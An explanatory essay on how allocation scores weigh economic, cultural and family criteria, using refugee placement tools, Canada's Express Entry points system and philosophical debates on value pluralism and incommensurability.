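# Weighing economic, cultural and family criteria in one allocation score

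## What a multi-criteria score is and how it decides

A multi-criteria allocation score is a number that a public body uses to allocate something scarce when the decision depends on several different kinds of consideration. Canada uses one to rank skilled immigrants, and the United States uses another to rank patients waiting for donor lungs. A German pilot project uses a score to rank towns for each asylum seeker. In immigration and refugee placement, the score may combine a person's chance of finding a job, the presence of a mosque or a church, and the distance to a sister's house. Whoever runs the system has to decide how much each of these counts.

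### The parts of a score

The general method goes by the name of multi-criteria decision analysis. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly with public-sector decisions in mind, sets out its usual form. A criterion is one respect in which people or places receive a score, such as job prospects, cultural life or closeness to relatives. A scale is the rule that turns a fact into a score, including which facts count as 0 and which as 1. (The guide runs its scales from 0 to 100, which makes no difference to the ranking.) A weight is the number that multiplies a criterion's score before the scores go into the sum, and by convention the weights add up to 1. With three criteria the total is

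V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

where each v is a score and each w is its weight. A total of this kind is an additive score.

Adding scores lets a good score on one criterion make up for a poor score on another. A town with few jobs can still come first if it does well enough on everything else. If the people running a system want nothing to make up for a certain failing, they can take that criterion out of the sum and turn it into a constraint, a condition that every permitted outcome must meet whatever the scores. The Government Analysis Function also warns that only the differences between totals are meaningful. A score of 0 marks the bottom of a scale and doesn't necessarily mean that a town has none of what is being measured, so a town with 0.8 is not twice as good as a town with 0.4.

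The three main goods discussed here are economic potential (employment and earnings), cultural practice (language, worship and community life) and family unity. Family unity means both keeping a household together and placing it near relatives outside it, and existing systems handle the two differently. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes software for a US resettlement agency that treats never splitting a family as a constraint. Living near relatives can be one criterion among others, though for some refugees, according to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), prior ties in the United States already determine where they go.

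Employment is the easiest of these goods to count, and in practice it is often used as a proxy for the rest. US agencies want to place refugees where they will fare best overall, but few signs of that are easy to track in the short run, so many agencies record whether a refugee has a job after 90 days. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020) describes this as the only outcome that the agencies had to report to the government. By contrast, the German pilot Match'In (2026), a project of the universities of Hildesheim and Erlangen-Nuremberg, collects health needs, qualifications, language skills, family relations and preferences, including hobbies and a wish to live close to nature. FAU's *"Match'In" Pilot Project* (2025) puts the number of criteria at around 60.

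### One family and three towns

An invented case shows the arithmetic. An official has to send one family to town A, B or C. The family's chance of a job is 60% in A, 45% in B and 30% in C. Its relatives live in C, some way from B and a long way from A, and B offers the most of the cultural life that the family wants. The official already has scores between 0 and 1 for culture and for closeness to relatives. To put the job chances on the same footing, the official stretches them so that the worst town gets 0 and the best gets 1. B lies halfway between 30% and 60%, so it gets 0.5. (Stretching is a choice too, and it can affect the result.)

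| Town | Chance of a job | Job score | Cultural life | Closeness to relatives | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| B | 45% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | **0.54** | 0.56 |
| C | 30% | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The weights are in the order jobs, culture, family. Each town is best on one criterion, so the choice depends on the weights as well as the facts about the towns. If one town had been best on every criterion, the official could have sent the family there without using the weights.

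With weights of 0.5 for jobs, 0.2 for culture and 0.3 for family, B's total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54. B wins, although A has better jobs and C has the relatives. If the official moves a tenth of the total weight from family to jobs, A wins by 0.60 to 0.56, even though nothing about the family or the towns has changed.

If the family goes to B instead of A, its chance of finding a job is 15 percentage points lower, but it gains in culture and closeness. Under the first set of weights, the loss in job chance takes 0.25 off the score and the gain adds 0.29. Under the second set, the same loss takes off 0.30 and the same gain adds 0.26.

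Together, the weights and scales imply a trade-off rate, which is how much of one good makes up for a given loss of another. Going from the worst score for closeness to the best makes up for an 18-percentage-point drop in the chance of finding work under the first set of weights, and a 10-point drop under the second. An official who finds it hard to say whether family should get a weight of 0.3 or 0.2 may find it easier to say whether having relatives in town is worth an 18-point drop in the chance of work, and the family could answer the question in that form too.

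### Choosing people and choosing places

The total in the example is a placement score because the official is ranking towns for a family already in the country. A selection score ranks people who are asking to come in. Both can use the same arithmetic, but scarcity affects them differently.

Express Entry, Canada's system for skilled immigrants, gives each candidate in its pool one total score under the Comprehensive Ranking System. According to *Express Entry*, the staff manual of the federal immigration department (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, or IRCC), officials hold rounds of invitations and choose how many people to invite based on the department's processing capacity and yearly targets. They invite that many from the top of the ranking, then publish the score of the last person invited, which is the cut-off.

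The department sets the number of places first, so the cut-off changes from round to round. Singh (2026), in *Latest Express Entry Draw On November 25 Issues 6,000 ITAs*, lists three recent rounds for French speakers. The department invited 5,000 people on 16 October 2026, with a cut-off of 435, and another 5,000 on 27 October, with a cut-off of 407. A French speaker with 410 points would have missed the first round but been invited in the second with the same score. On 25 November the department invited 6,000 people and the cut-off fell to 401. That drop is harder to interpret because IRCC's *Canada refocusing Express Entry on top talent that drives economic growth* (2026) announced extra points for high-wage work from 3 November.

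IRCC's *Rounds of invitations* explains that when several candidates share the lowest score, the department decides between them by the date and time they submitted their profiles, not by the criteria. In the November round, the cutoff for candidates with 401 points was 21:59:55 UTC on 12 September.

A placement score needs a number for every combination of household and place. The US data used in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment* covered about 40 locations, so each family had about 40 predicted employment scores. Everyone is placed somewhere, so those who lose out get a worse match rather than a refusal. This approach assumes that different places suit different people. If every family did best in the same town, the score could only be used to decide who went there. The FAU team reports that German municipalities do suit different people, an unsurprising finding, though it is the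 project's assessment of itself.

Openings are scarce because each place has a capacity limit, the number of people or households it can take. Suppose that town B has one opening left and a second family also wants it. The second family's totals are 0.60 for B and 0.20 for A, and A has room for both families. An official who wants the largest sum sends the first family to A and the second to B, for a sum of 1.10. The reverse placement gives 0.74. The first family is the one sent to A because this lowers its total by only 0.04, while sending the second family there would lower that family's total by 0.40.

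This is harder because families arrive throughout the year. The agency that Ahani and colleagues worked with receives a batch of refugees each week and has to stay within each local office's yearly capacity, so a slot it fills in March is unavailable in September. Methods that take the best match available each week, as current practice roughly does, reached under 90% of the predicted employment possible if the agency had known the whole year's arrivals in advance. The researchers' algorithm, which accounts for likely later arrivals, reached over 98%.

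*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swiss trial that measured actual employment. The tool it tested, GeoMatch, predicts how likely each refugee household is to find work in each canton, then recommends cantons to maximize total predicted employment within fixed quotas. Placement officers make the final decision. Between 2020 and 2023, the Swiss authorities gave about half of some 2,000 cases a recommendation from the tool and the other half a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which cases had received the tool's recommendation.

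Over the first three years, adults in the control group were in work for 22.3% of months, and GeoMatch's recommendations raised that by 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33, so the average gain could be very small. The gain was larger, at 3.9 points, for households placed in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic. GeoMatch had limited data, with nothing on education, occupation or language skills, and a version with more information might do better. The trial is good evidence that a placement score can improve the outcome it targets, but GeoMatch targets only employment, so the trial did not test whether a score that included cultural life and relatives would serve families better.

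### Several goods and one ranking

Combining economic, cultural and family criteria into one score touches on an old philosophical dispute about whether there is one basic value or several. Value monists hold that there is only one, commonly taken to be pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences, and that other things are good because of their relation to it. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which do not all reduce to one. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, illustrates the appeal of pluralism with a mayor who rightly decides to build a highway through a forest but still regrets the loss of the forest. If only one thing mattered and the highway brought more of it, the regret would be hard to explain. A pluralist can explain it easily, because less traffic does not replace the forest. Monists answer that people can also regret missing a particular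 form of a good, such as the pleasure one option would have brought, even when they chose the option with more value overall.

An official who uses several criteria may still be a monist, who believes there is only one basic value. Elinor Mason's *Value Pluralism* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes foundational pluralism, on which there are several basic values, from a weaker kind, on which people choose among many goods that all serve one deeper value. A monist who accepts the weaker kind could use the three-town table as it stands and treat every column as evidence about the family's well-being. The weights would then be something like factual estimates, and research on how families fare could show that they were wrong. For a foundational pluralist, research can show how having a sister nearby affects a family, but somebody still has to judge how much that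 matters compared with a job.

Monists argue that weighing requires a common value. Many pluralists disagree. Mason quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called the assumption "utterly baseless" and observed that people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without turning either into the other. She also discusses the philosopher James Griffin, who argued that ranking needs a common scale but no common value behind it. In his view, people rank options by their worth to a life, and the quantities are derived from the rankings. Mason finds it hard to see what "worth to one's life" could be if not a basic value. Goods that can't be measured in a common unit, which philosophers call incommensurable, raise further difficulties.

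Scarcity gives the pluralist a simpler reason to accept a ranking. If B has one opening and two families could use it, some rule has to decide which of them, if either, gets it. A queue ranks the families by date, a lottery ranks them by luck, and an officer who decides by feel ranks them with weights that nobody else can inspect. So a pluralist can accept a single order as a rule for acting without believing that 0.54 measures an amount of anything, and can still think that the family in B has lost some job chances that a congregation does not replace. The Government Analysis Function similarly treats a score as an aid to deciders, indicating what they should choose if they are consistent with the preferences they have already stated.

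### What the table leaves open

The 45% chance of a job in town B is a forecast, presumably based on how earlier arrivals fared, and it may be wrong for this family. The 0.4 for cultural life in C is someone's judgment. So is the choice to weight relatives at 0.3 instead of 0.2, which was enough to move the family from A to B. The Match'In team had to make such choices. Its trade fair slides list the questions it worked through (Match'In, 2024): which criteria experts regard as "must haves", how to turn them into measurable indicators, and how to weight those indicators.

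Even when people agree on the numbers, their meaning is not obvious. Closeness to relatives might count because it makes the family happier, because an aunt can look after the children while the parents work, or because the town then spends less on support. Each reason would justify a different scale and probably a different weight.

People may also object to the result. The parents might prefer C, whatever the total, while their teenage daughter might prefer A. Match'In began with adults travelling alone and is now being extended to families, so its designers need a procedure that accounts for every member's needs. Officials in Town B may have their own view of whom the town can house, and the second family, which wanted the same opening, may object too.

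## Deciding what the score is for and whose good each criterion serves

The official choosing among the three towns gave closeness to relatives a weight of 0.3. Whether that weight is sensible depends on why closeness is in the score. One possible reason is that people with relatives nearby find work sooner. Closeness is then only a predictor of employment, and the official should drop it if it predicts poorly. But if closeness is included because living near relatives is good in itself, employment data can't show that it deserves no weight.

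The difference affects the arithmetic. Suppose the official cares only about work, and the forecasters already took the family's relatives into account when they estimated the chance of a job in each of the three towns. The forecasts then cover everything the official cares about, so the right weight for closeness is zero and the family goes to A. A weight of 0.3 would count the relatives' help with job-hunting twice. An official who regards family life as an end can keep the 0.3 without double counting, because the forecasts cover only the relatives' effect on the parents' employment.

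Canada's Comprehensive Ranking System contains both kinds of criteria. In 2026 the immigration department assessed them all as predictors, and the family points performed poorly.

### Family and language points since 1967

Canada began to score immigrants in 1967. The first grid had 100 points, with up to 10 for knowing English and French and up to 5 for having a relative in the country, and applicants normally needed 50. Dependants of people already in Canada came by a separate route that did not use points. A new grid in 2002 put relatives under the heading of "adaptability", with 5 points for a relative in Canada and up to 5 for a spouse's education. The heading suggests that officials valued relatives mainly for helping immigrants settle.

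When Express Entry opened in 2015, its ranking score had points for language but none for a brother or sister. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, added 15 points for a sibling in Canada in June 2017. Its *Express Entry improvements* (2017) gives the reason that newcomers with siblings in Canada integrate better. The same reform gave 15 extra points for strong French, or 30 for strong French together with English, because French-speaking newcomers help Francophone minority communities grow and prosper. Express Entry selects people for the parts of Canada outside Quebec, where French speakers are a minority. CIC News' *New Changes to the Express Entry Comprehensive Ranking System Now In Effect* (2017) quotes a further reason from the department, that a sibling improves "health and social outcomes", and none of these reasons mentions earnings.

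The department raised the French points to 25 and 50 in 2020. By early 2026, a candidate could get 15 points for a sibling, 25 or 50 for French, up to 40 for an accompanying spouse's education, language and work experience, and 600 for a provincial or territorial nomination. The 600 points put a nominated candidate ahead of almost everyone else.

Points for a job offer have changed much more. They started at 600, and in November 2016 the department cut them to 50 or 200, depending on the position. In March 2025 it removed them altogether because of fraud, although it still regards a job offer as a strong predictor of economic success. So the points have never been purely a forecast, because a good predictor can lose its points if people find ways to fake it.

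### The April 2026 proposal

In its April 2026 discussion paper, *Consultations on Reforms to Express Entry's Federal High Skilled Programs*, IRCC proposed a simpler score. One of its guiding principles was to "focus on the strongest predictors of economic success". The department found that age, education, official languages and Canadian work experience predict economic outcomes well. Earnings in Canada as a temporary resident are among the best predictors. Siblings, spouses' attributes and study in Canada are weaker predictors. The department therefore considered removing or changing the points for all three, as well as the extra points for French.

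The department's case rests partly on simplicity. Candidates face a long grid with overlapping parts, and even a small criterion like the sibling points can decide who gets an invitation. The department also had evidence that the core of the score works. Main applicants with more than 400 points from the core criteria generally earn more than those with fewer, both in the year they arrive and later. (The main applicant, or principal applicant, is the person whose profile the system ranks, and may bring a spouse and children.) Among main applicants admitted between 2015 and 2022, over 94% had jobs, and median earnings ran from about $58,000 to $80,000 one to five years after admission. The system gave family points for much of that period, so they can't have damaged the economic aim much, though these results don't show that they helped it.

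The department had a different argument for dropping the French points. Since 2023 it has been able to hold separate rounds for French speakers. A separate round of a set size can guarantee that a particular number of French speakers get in, while extra points only improve their chances in an open round. The department could therefore pursue the same aim without the points. This seems right as far as it goes, and IRCC's *Speaking notes for the Honourable Lena Metlege Diab* (2026) confirm that the French rounds were to continue in 2026.

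The discussion paper offers no such replacement for the sibling points. If they went, Express Entry would simply stop counting siblings.

### What the test could show

The argument against the sibling points has two premises. The first is that the score should contain only good predictors of the main applicant's economic outcomes, and the second is that having a sibling in Canada is a poor predictor of them. Research can establish the second premise, but the first is a decision about what the score is for, and the department had not always decided this the same way. In 2017 it defended the points by citing integration, health and social outcomes. The family points fail if earnings are the only aim, but they may never have been meant to predict earnings.

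The department also found siblings a "weaker predictor" only in comparison with criteria such as education and fluency, so they could still have some effect. The discussion paper gives figures for other criteria, but not for siblings. For example, people at level 6 on Canada's scale of language ability tend to earn 8% more than people at levels 4 and 5. Without a similar figure for siblings, a reader can't tell whether 15 points is far too many or roughly right, even assuming that only earnings matter.

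The choice of outcome matters even more for spouses. The department tested how well a spouse's education, language and experience predict the main applicant's economic outcomes. Unsurprisingly, they predict these less well than the main applicant's own education does. They presumably predict the spouse's own earnings much better, but the department did not test that. Even a government that cared only about money might want to count those earnings, since a household pays tax on both incomes.

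The department could reply that Express Entry is an economic program and that family has its own route. The federal skilled programs in Express Entry account for only about 30% of all planned permanent admissions. Keeping the routes separate is reasonable if the family route covers the relationships that Express Entry ignores. Canada's Family Class, through which residents sponsor relatives, covers spouses, dependent children, parents and grandparents, but it normally excludes adult siblings. *Which families belong* (2026) recommends opening it to relatives outside the nuclear family. Until that happens, the 15 points are one of the few ways an adult brother or sister counts under Canadian immigration rules.

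### How a spouse can lower a score

A candidate whose spouse comes along is scored on a lower set of points for age, education, language and work experience. A candidate whose spouse stays behind gets the same points as a single person. The spouse's own attributes can win back up to 40 points for a candidate who brings them, so these points do not reward keeping a couple together.

Readers can calculate the effect from the tables in IRCC's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria*. For example, a candidate might be 30, with a master's degree, level 9 English and one year of work in Canada, and have a spouse with a bachelor's degree, level 7 English and no work experience in Canada.

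| | Spouse stays behind | Spouse comes too |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 105 | 95 |
| Education | 135 | 126 |
| English | 124 | 116 |
| One year of Canadian work | 40 | 35 |
| Degree combined with strong English | 50 | 50 |
| Spouse's own points | – | 20 |
| **Total** | **454** | **442** |

Bringing the spouse lowers this candidate's score by 12 points. The candidate loses 32 points on the first four rows, and a spouse who has never worked in Canada would earn back only 30, even with a doctorate and excellent English.

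The department acknowledged in its discussion paper that the spousal grid had in some cases reduced a candidate's score and chances of an invitation, and that this may have affected decisions to immigrate as a family. It called the consequence unintended but did not say how many couples had separated for the sake of points, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The spousal grid makes sense as an attempt at prediction. The department says it is meant to reflect how a spouse's characteristics affect the main applicant's economic outcomes. Somebody who wanted the score to support family unity would not have built it this way, so removing the grid could be good for families, provided that the department gave everyone the points that single people now get. Removing the sibling points, however, would take away an advantage that families now have. The discussion paper groups both under family factors,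 and a reader who is simply for or against "family points" will miss this difference.

### A wider definition of success

World Education Services objected to the target itself. The non-profit has a stake in the outcome because it has assessed foreign qualifications for Canadian immigration applicants since 2013. In *Immigration, Refugees, and Citizenship Canada Consultation* (2026), it warns against relying on "an incomplete definition" of success and argues that immigration is most valuable to Canada when people stay for the long term and reach their potential. It wanted the department to measure whether people find work that matches their skills, how long that takes, whether they feel they belong, and how much they earn over their working years in the country. The department would then have to work out again which criteria predict success.

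The last of these measures shows why retention matters even on purely economic grounds. An engineer who earns $100,000 a year and leaves after three years earns $300,000 in Canada, while a nurse who earns $70,000 a year and stays for twenty years earns $1.4 million. A study of earnings that covers only people still in the country could miss this difference. If having a sibling in Canada makes people more likely to stay, the sibling points could have an economic justification that doesn't show up in annual earnings.

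World Education Services suggested that the department may be undervaluing family ties in this way. Its submission didn't estimate how much siblings affect retention, so it supports doing that research but doesn't justify keeping exactly 15 points.

This is still mostly an argument about predictors. Family ties matter here because they help people settle and stay, which benefits Canada. If better research showed that siblings make no difference to retention, that argument for the points would fail too. The points could then be defended only on the ground that living in the same country as a sibling is good in itself. Belonging is harder to classify. World Education Services listed it among the indicators of success, which makes it part of the target, but described all of those indicators as capturing "long-term value to Canada". A sense of belonging is presumably also valuable to the person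 who has it.

### The consultation and the November change

The department held a public survey from 23 April to 24 May 2026. IRCC's *2026 consultations on Express Entry reforms* (2026) reports about 17,500 responses, and 72% of respondents hoped to immigrate through Express Entry. It also lists 109 roundtable participants, 1,021 people at information sessions and 42 written submissions. The department cautioned that the results do not represent the Canadian population. Singh (2026), an immigration consultant, described opinion on key proposals as deeply divided in a trade news site article, *Canada's New Express Entry Changes Expose 5 Major Risks*.

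It would be hard to learn from such a survey what the score should be for, because candidates had a reason to defend the criteria that suited them. A respondent with a brother in Toronto stood to lose 15 points, which would help a rival without one. Their answers are still useful evidence about how the rules affect candidates. Respondents could identify themselves as potential candidates, successful applicants, employers, advisers, researchers, service providers or members of the general public, or remain anonymous. There was no category for relatives already in Canada, whereas Francophone organizations had a place at the roundtables and information sessions.

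On 16 October the minister announced changes that took effect on 3 November. According to IRCC's *2026 Changes to points for Canadian work experience and job offers* (2026), a new "labour market integration" factor is worth up to 150 points, or 140 for a candidate with an accompanying spouse. It includes the existing points for length of Canadian work experience (up to 80) and adds up to 70 for work in a high-wage occupation. Candidates can instead get 50, 70 or 100 points for a job offer in such an occupation, and the system uses whichever option gives more.

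An occupation qualifies as high-wage if its median wage is at least 1.3 times the national median. A year of Canadian work in such an occupation brings 20 extra points, rising to 40 at 1.5 times the national median and 70 at twice, regardless of what the candidate personally earned. The department knew that a person's own earnings in Canada were one of the strongest predictors. According to its discussion paper, it preferred the occupation's median because individual pay reflects differences between men and women and between regions, and because people might work excessive hours in low-paid jobs to look like high earners. So even in the most economic part of the score, the department accepted a rougher predictor, partly for the sake of fairness.

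The department kept the criteria it had called weaker. In late November 2026 the grid still gave 15 points for a sibling, 25 or 50 for French, up to 40 for a spouse's attributes, 15 or 30 for study in Canada and 600 for a nomination. It also still had a lower set of points for candidates who bring a spouse.

The sibling points nevertheless count for less than they did. Before 3 November, a candidate with a sister in Canada scored 15 points more than an otherwise identical candidate who had no sibling there but had worked for a year in an occupation at the lowest high-wage level. Now she scores 5 points less, or 55 points less if the other candidate's occupation is at the highest level. The department changed the trade-off rate between family and work without changing the family points, so a list of the criteria that were kept would not show the change.

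### Whose good each criterion serves

Something called an end can serve different parties. The Canadian debate includes four possible beneficiaries: the state, the migrant, a relative already in Canada and a minority community. A nomination adds a fifth, the province, which uses it to choose immigrants for its own region. The table gives the department's stated reasons and a judgment about who benefits.

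| Criterion | Reason the department has given | Who stands to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High-wage work in Canada | It predicts employment and earnings | Public finances and employers; also the migrant |
| Sibling in Canada | It helps a newcomer to integrate | The migrant; also the sibling |
| Spouse's education, language and work | They affect the main applicant's economic outcomes | Public finances and employers |
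| Extra points for French | Newcomers support Francophone minority communities, and employers need French and bilingual workers | French speakers already in Canada; employers |

Minister Lena Metlege Diab described the ranking criteria in February 2026 as "the things employers are looking for". That description fits the high-wage points well but the sibling points badly, because few employers care whether an applicant has a sibling in Canada.

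The department's definition of each criterion ought to depend partly on who is supposed to benefit. The sibling rule, for example, gives points to a candidate if the candidate or the spouse has an adult brother or sister who lives in Canada as a citizen or permanent resident. A second sibling adds no points. If the purpose is practical help for the newcomer, it is odd that someone who plans to live in Vancouver gets full points for a sister across the continent in Halifax but none for a cousin on the same street. If the purpose is to benefit the sister, her address may matter less, but it would be relevant whether she has other family in Canada and whether she wants her brother to come. The 2017 announcements described siblings only as people who help newcomers and did not mention what the sibling gains.

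The French points have a similar difficulty. Candidates earn them by passing a language test, without having to live in a French-speaking community or take part in its life. The points double for candidates who also know English, which makes sense if employers also want bilingual staff but would be strange if the only aim were to support a French-speaking minority. Because one number serves both groups, nobody can say how many of the 50 points are for the community.

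### Why the total is not anyone's welfare

A choice that makes a candidate worse off can still raise the candidate's score. Under the spousal grid, the candidate in the earlier calculation gains 12 points by leaving the spouse behind, which would make most couples worse off. A high score is therefore not a reliable measure of a person's welfare, even if it suggests that the person would do well in Canada.

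Earnings don't measure the migrant's gain either, because the score takes no account of what the person would have had otherwise. An engineer who earns $90,000 at home and would earn $95,000 in Canada gains $5,000 a year by moving. A mechanic who would go from $15,000 to $60,000 gains $45,000. A score built on predicted Canadian earnings favors the engineer. That is perfectly coherent if the purpose is to raise tax revenue or fill well-paid jobs. It would be a poor way to find the person whose life would improve most. (Whether a state owes anything to people who are not yet its residents is a separate question about justification.)

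The total is even harder to interpret when the criteria benefit different people. Two candidates might each have 400 points before the last few criteria are counted. The first speaks both French and English and gets 50 more, for a total of 450. The second has a sister in Canada, worth 15, and a year in an occupation at the middle high-wage level, worth 40, for a total of 455. The second candidate ranks higher, but the 5-point difference doesn't measure a gain to any one person. Ranking that candidate first favours the sister and an employer over a French-speaking community, and the department decided how to trade off their interests when it set the weights.

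It is more accurate to treat 455 as a place in a queue under a policy that serves several groups than as an estimate of the benefit to everybody together. The second reading is coherent, but the points would then have to reflect how much each affected person gains, including the sister, the spouse and the candidate who would otherwise stay at home. Nothing in the department's published reasons suggests that it set them this way. There is nothing wrong with a policy that serves several groups, but its defenders need to say which group each criterion is for, because evidence that refutes a criterion for one group may be irrelevant to another. For example, data on the migrant's earnings can't show that the sister gains nothing.

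The same issue arises with the family and the three towns, where Town B won under the official's first set of weights. If closeness was in the score for the family's sake, the totals leave out the good of the aunt who lives in C. Suppose the official decides to count her gain from having the family nearby, using the same closeness scores and another weight of 0.3. B rises from 0.54 to 0.63 and C from 0.38 to 0.68, while A stays at 0.50. (The weights now add up to 1.3, but dividing everything by 1.3 would not change the order.) C now wins, although the family's own prospects have not changed. The official is also assuming that the aunt would be glad to have them nearby, and could find out only by asking her.

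## Asking whether income, culture and family can be compared

When the official added the aunt's gain to the family's, C replaced B at the top. That sum, like every additive score, depends on a trade-off rate. A common objection is that no such rate exists, because a job and a sister have nothing measurable in common. Even if that is true, it may still be possible to rank them.

Goods are incommensurable when no common unit measures them. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recommended keeping "incommensurable" for goods that lack a common scale, which is the sense used here. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised the entry in June 2025, and it now applies the word to options that are incomparable as defined above.

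### Ranking without a common unit

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. If a square has sides of length 1, no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of its diagonal, yet the diagonal is longer than the side. Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that real numbers now measure both lengths, so they are not truly incommensurable. The example still shows how two things can be ranked without a common unit. A family could be right that C is better than A even if there is no answer to how much better.

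An additive score needs more than a ranking, however. It also needs a rate at which one good substitutes for another, and goods with no common unit have no general rate for a weight to measure. Chang draws this conclusion about cost-benefit analysis, where a government setting safety standards can't accurately measure the lives saved and the price of the equipment as amounts of the same thing. She also notes that Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value, hinted that a stipulated currency might do well enough for "practical purposes". An official could likewise defend weights as stipulations that work well enough in practice.

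Some allocation decisions also depend on how large the differences between totals are. When two families wanted the last opening in B, B scored higher than A for both, and the official gave it to the family that stood to lose more. If the totals only rank the options, the sizes of those losses are meaningless, and the score gives no reason to prefer either family.

Chang adds that things can only be compared in some particular respect. Two careers might be incomparable as ways to live well, even though one clearly offers more financial security. A score that aims only at earnings therefore avoids most of the difficulty, which arises when the score includes family closeness and cultural life for their own sake.

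### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options cannot be ranked comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

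The same argument works for towns. Suppose B is full and the parents know A and C well. A offers a 60% chance of a job, while C offers a 30% chance and is where the mother's sister lives.

1. A is not better for the family than C, and C is not better than A.
2. A new employer raises the chance of a job in A to 62%. Call the improved town A+. It is better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than C.
4. So A and C were not equally good. If they had been, anything better than A would also have been better than C.

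The conclusion follows from the other steps, but the parents have to supply the judgments about C, and another family might not share them. These judgments are most plausible when the options differ greatly and the improvement is small. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), compare a week in Iceland with a week in Seoul, where a better meal on the flight to Reykjavik would hardly settle the choice. A large improvement might settle it. If the chance of a job in A rose to 95%, the parents could well choose A, so the argument doesn't show that work can never outweigh a sister.

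No additive score can reproduce this pattern. With weights of 0.44 for jobs, 0.2 for culture and 0.36 for family, A and C both total 0.44. If the official keeps the old scale and lets it run slightly past 1, the extra two points of job chance raise A's total to 0.47, and the official sends the family to A. Other weights would not help, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, makes the general point that when neither option is better and they are not equal, no pair of numbers can represent how they rank.

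### Four explanations of the unranked towns

The most ordinary explanation is that one town is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the parents don't know which. This would explain their reaction to the new employer, because someone who can't tell whether A or C is better won't find out by learning that A has improved slightly. If ignorance is the full explanation, a complete ranking is the right kind of answer, and the official's ranking may be correct. A close result would be a reason to find out more, such as how often the aunt could look after the children.

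Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance explains every case. They cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who had to choose between caring for his mother and leaving for Britain to join the Free French. He could not have learned from more study, or more advice from friends, whether his duty to his country outweighed his duty to his mother. The example is persuasive but not conclusive, since there might be a right answer that nobody can discover.

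Raz's own explanation was that A and C are incomparable, because each has good reasons in its favor and neither set defeats the other. If he is right, a total that puts A+ ahead by 0.03 implies a superiority that doesn't exist. But Raz thought a person may reasonably choose either of two incomparable options, so on his view the official does nothing wrong by following the score. The official should not, however, tell the family that A was the better town for them.

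Ruth Chang thinks Raz's argument overlooks a possibility. Besides one being better or worse than the other, or the two being equal, two options can be on a par, which means they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose we make C worse in small steps, first lengthening the bus ride to the aunt and then reducing the number of jobs, until it is plainly worse than A and therefore comparable with it. Chang holds that when two options are very different, a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So every version of C in the series, including the original, is comparable with A.

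Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of the word "comparable". Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The objection is serious because Chang's argument depends on repeating a step that looks harmless each time.

If A and C are on a par, a complete ranking misdescribes them. Chang calls this a "value distortion" in an interview about artificial intelligence, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026). Her remedy is for the chooser to commit to one option and thereby gain a new reason for it. This suits the clarinettist better than the official, whose commitment would decide how somebody else lives. It would be more natural for the parents to commit.

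Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), argues that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. If C stays fixed and the chance of a job in A is 30%, A has no advantage and C is definitely better. Near 100%, A may be definitely better. At some chances in between, it is neither true nor false that A is better. Philosophers call each way of making a vague word precise a sharpening, and A is definitely better only if it is better on every sharpening. One sharpening of "better" might treat what C offers in family and culture as worth 25 points of job chance, and another might treat it as worth 40. A is 30 points ahead on jobs, so it is better on the first sharpening and worse on the second.

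Broome once based his view on a general principle about vague comparisons, which he now concedes has counterexamples. He still thinks it may hold in common cases, but his main argument concerns a sequence of choices. Suppose Sartre's student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain on Monday to stay with his mother. On Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it, though he could have had the safer one. If leaving and staying were incomparable, each choice was permissible by itself, and it is hard to say where he went wrong. If the comparison was vague, at least one of the two choices was wrong on every sharpening, though not necessarily the same one each time.

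Of the explanations other than ignorance, vagueness is the most compatible with a complete ranking. An official who fixes the weights chooses one way to make a vague comparison precise, as a legislature does when it sets the age of adulthood at 18. Applying the same weights every time also prevents the student's mistake. An official who prefers C to A at 62% will not later prefer A at 58%. The remaining risk is that people will mistake a borderline result for a definite one.

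### Putting a rate on a sister

Under the official's original weights, full closeness to relatives made up for an 18-point drop in the chance of work. Some philosophers would object to comparing the two at all. Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different goods in different ways, and that comparing their overall worth can misrepresent them. Her example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a person who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. In ordinary moral thinking, we ask what she owes her mother and her friend, and we don't need a common measure of what they are worth. Anderson concludes that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false when it serves no practical function.

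Raz observed that people are typically indignant when offered cash to spend a month away from a husband or wife. He thought that refusing to see companionship as exchangeable for money is part of having such a relationship. A critic of placement scores could object to the 18 points on similar grounds, because measuring a sister's value in job chances wrongly treats her as a local amenity.

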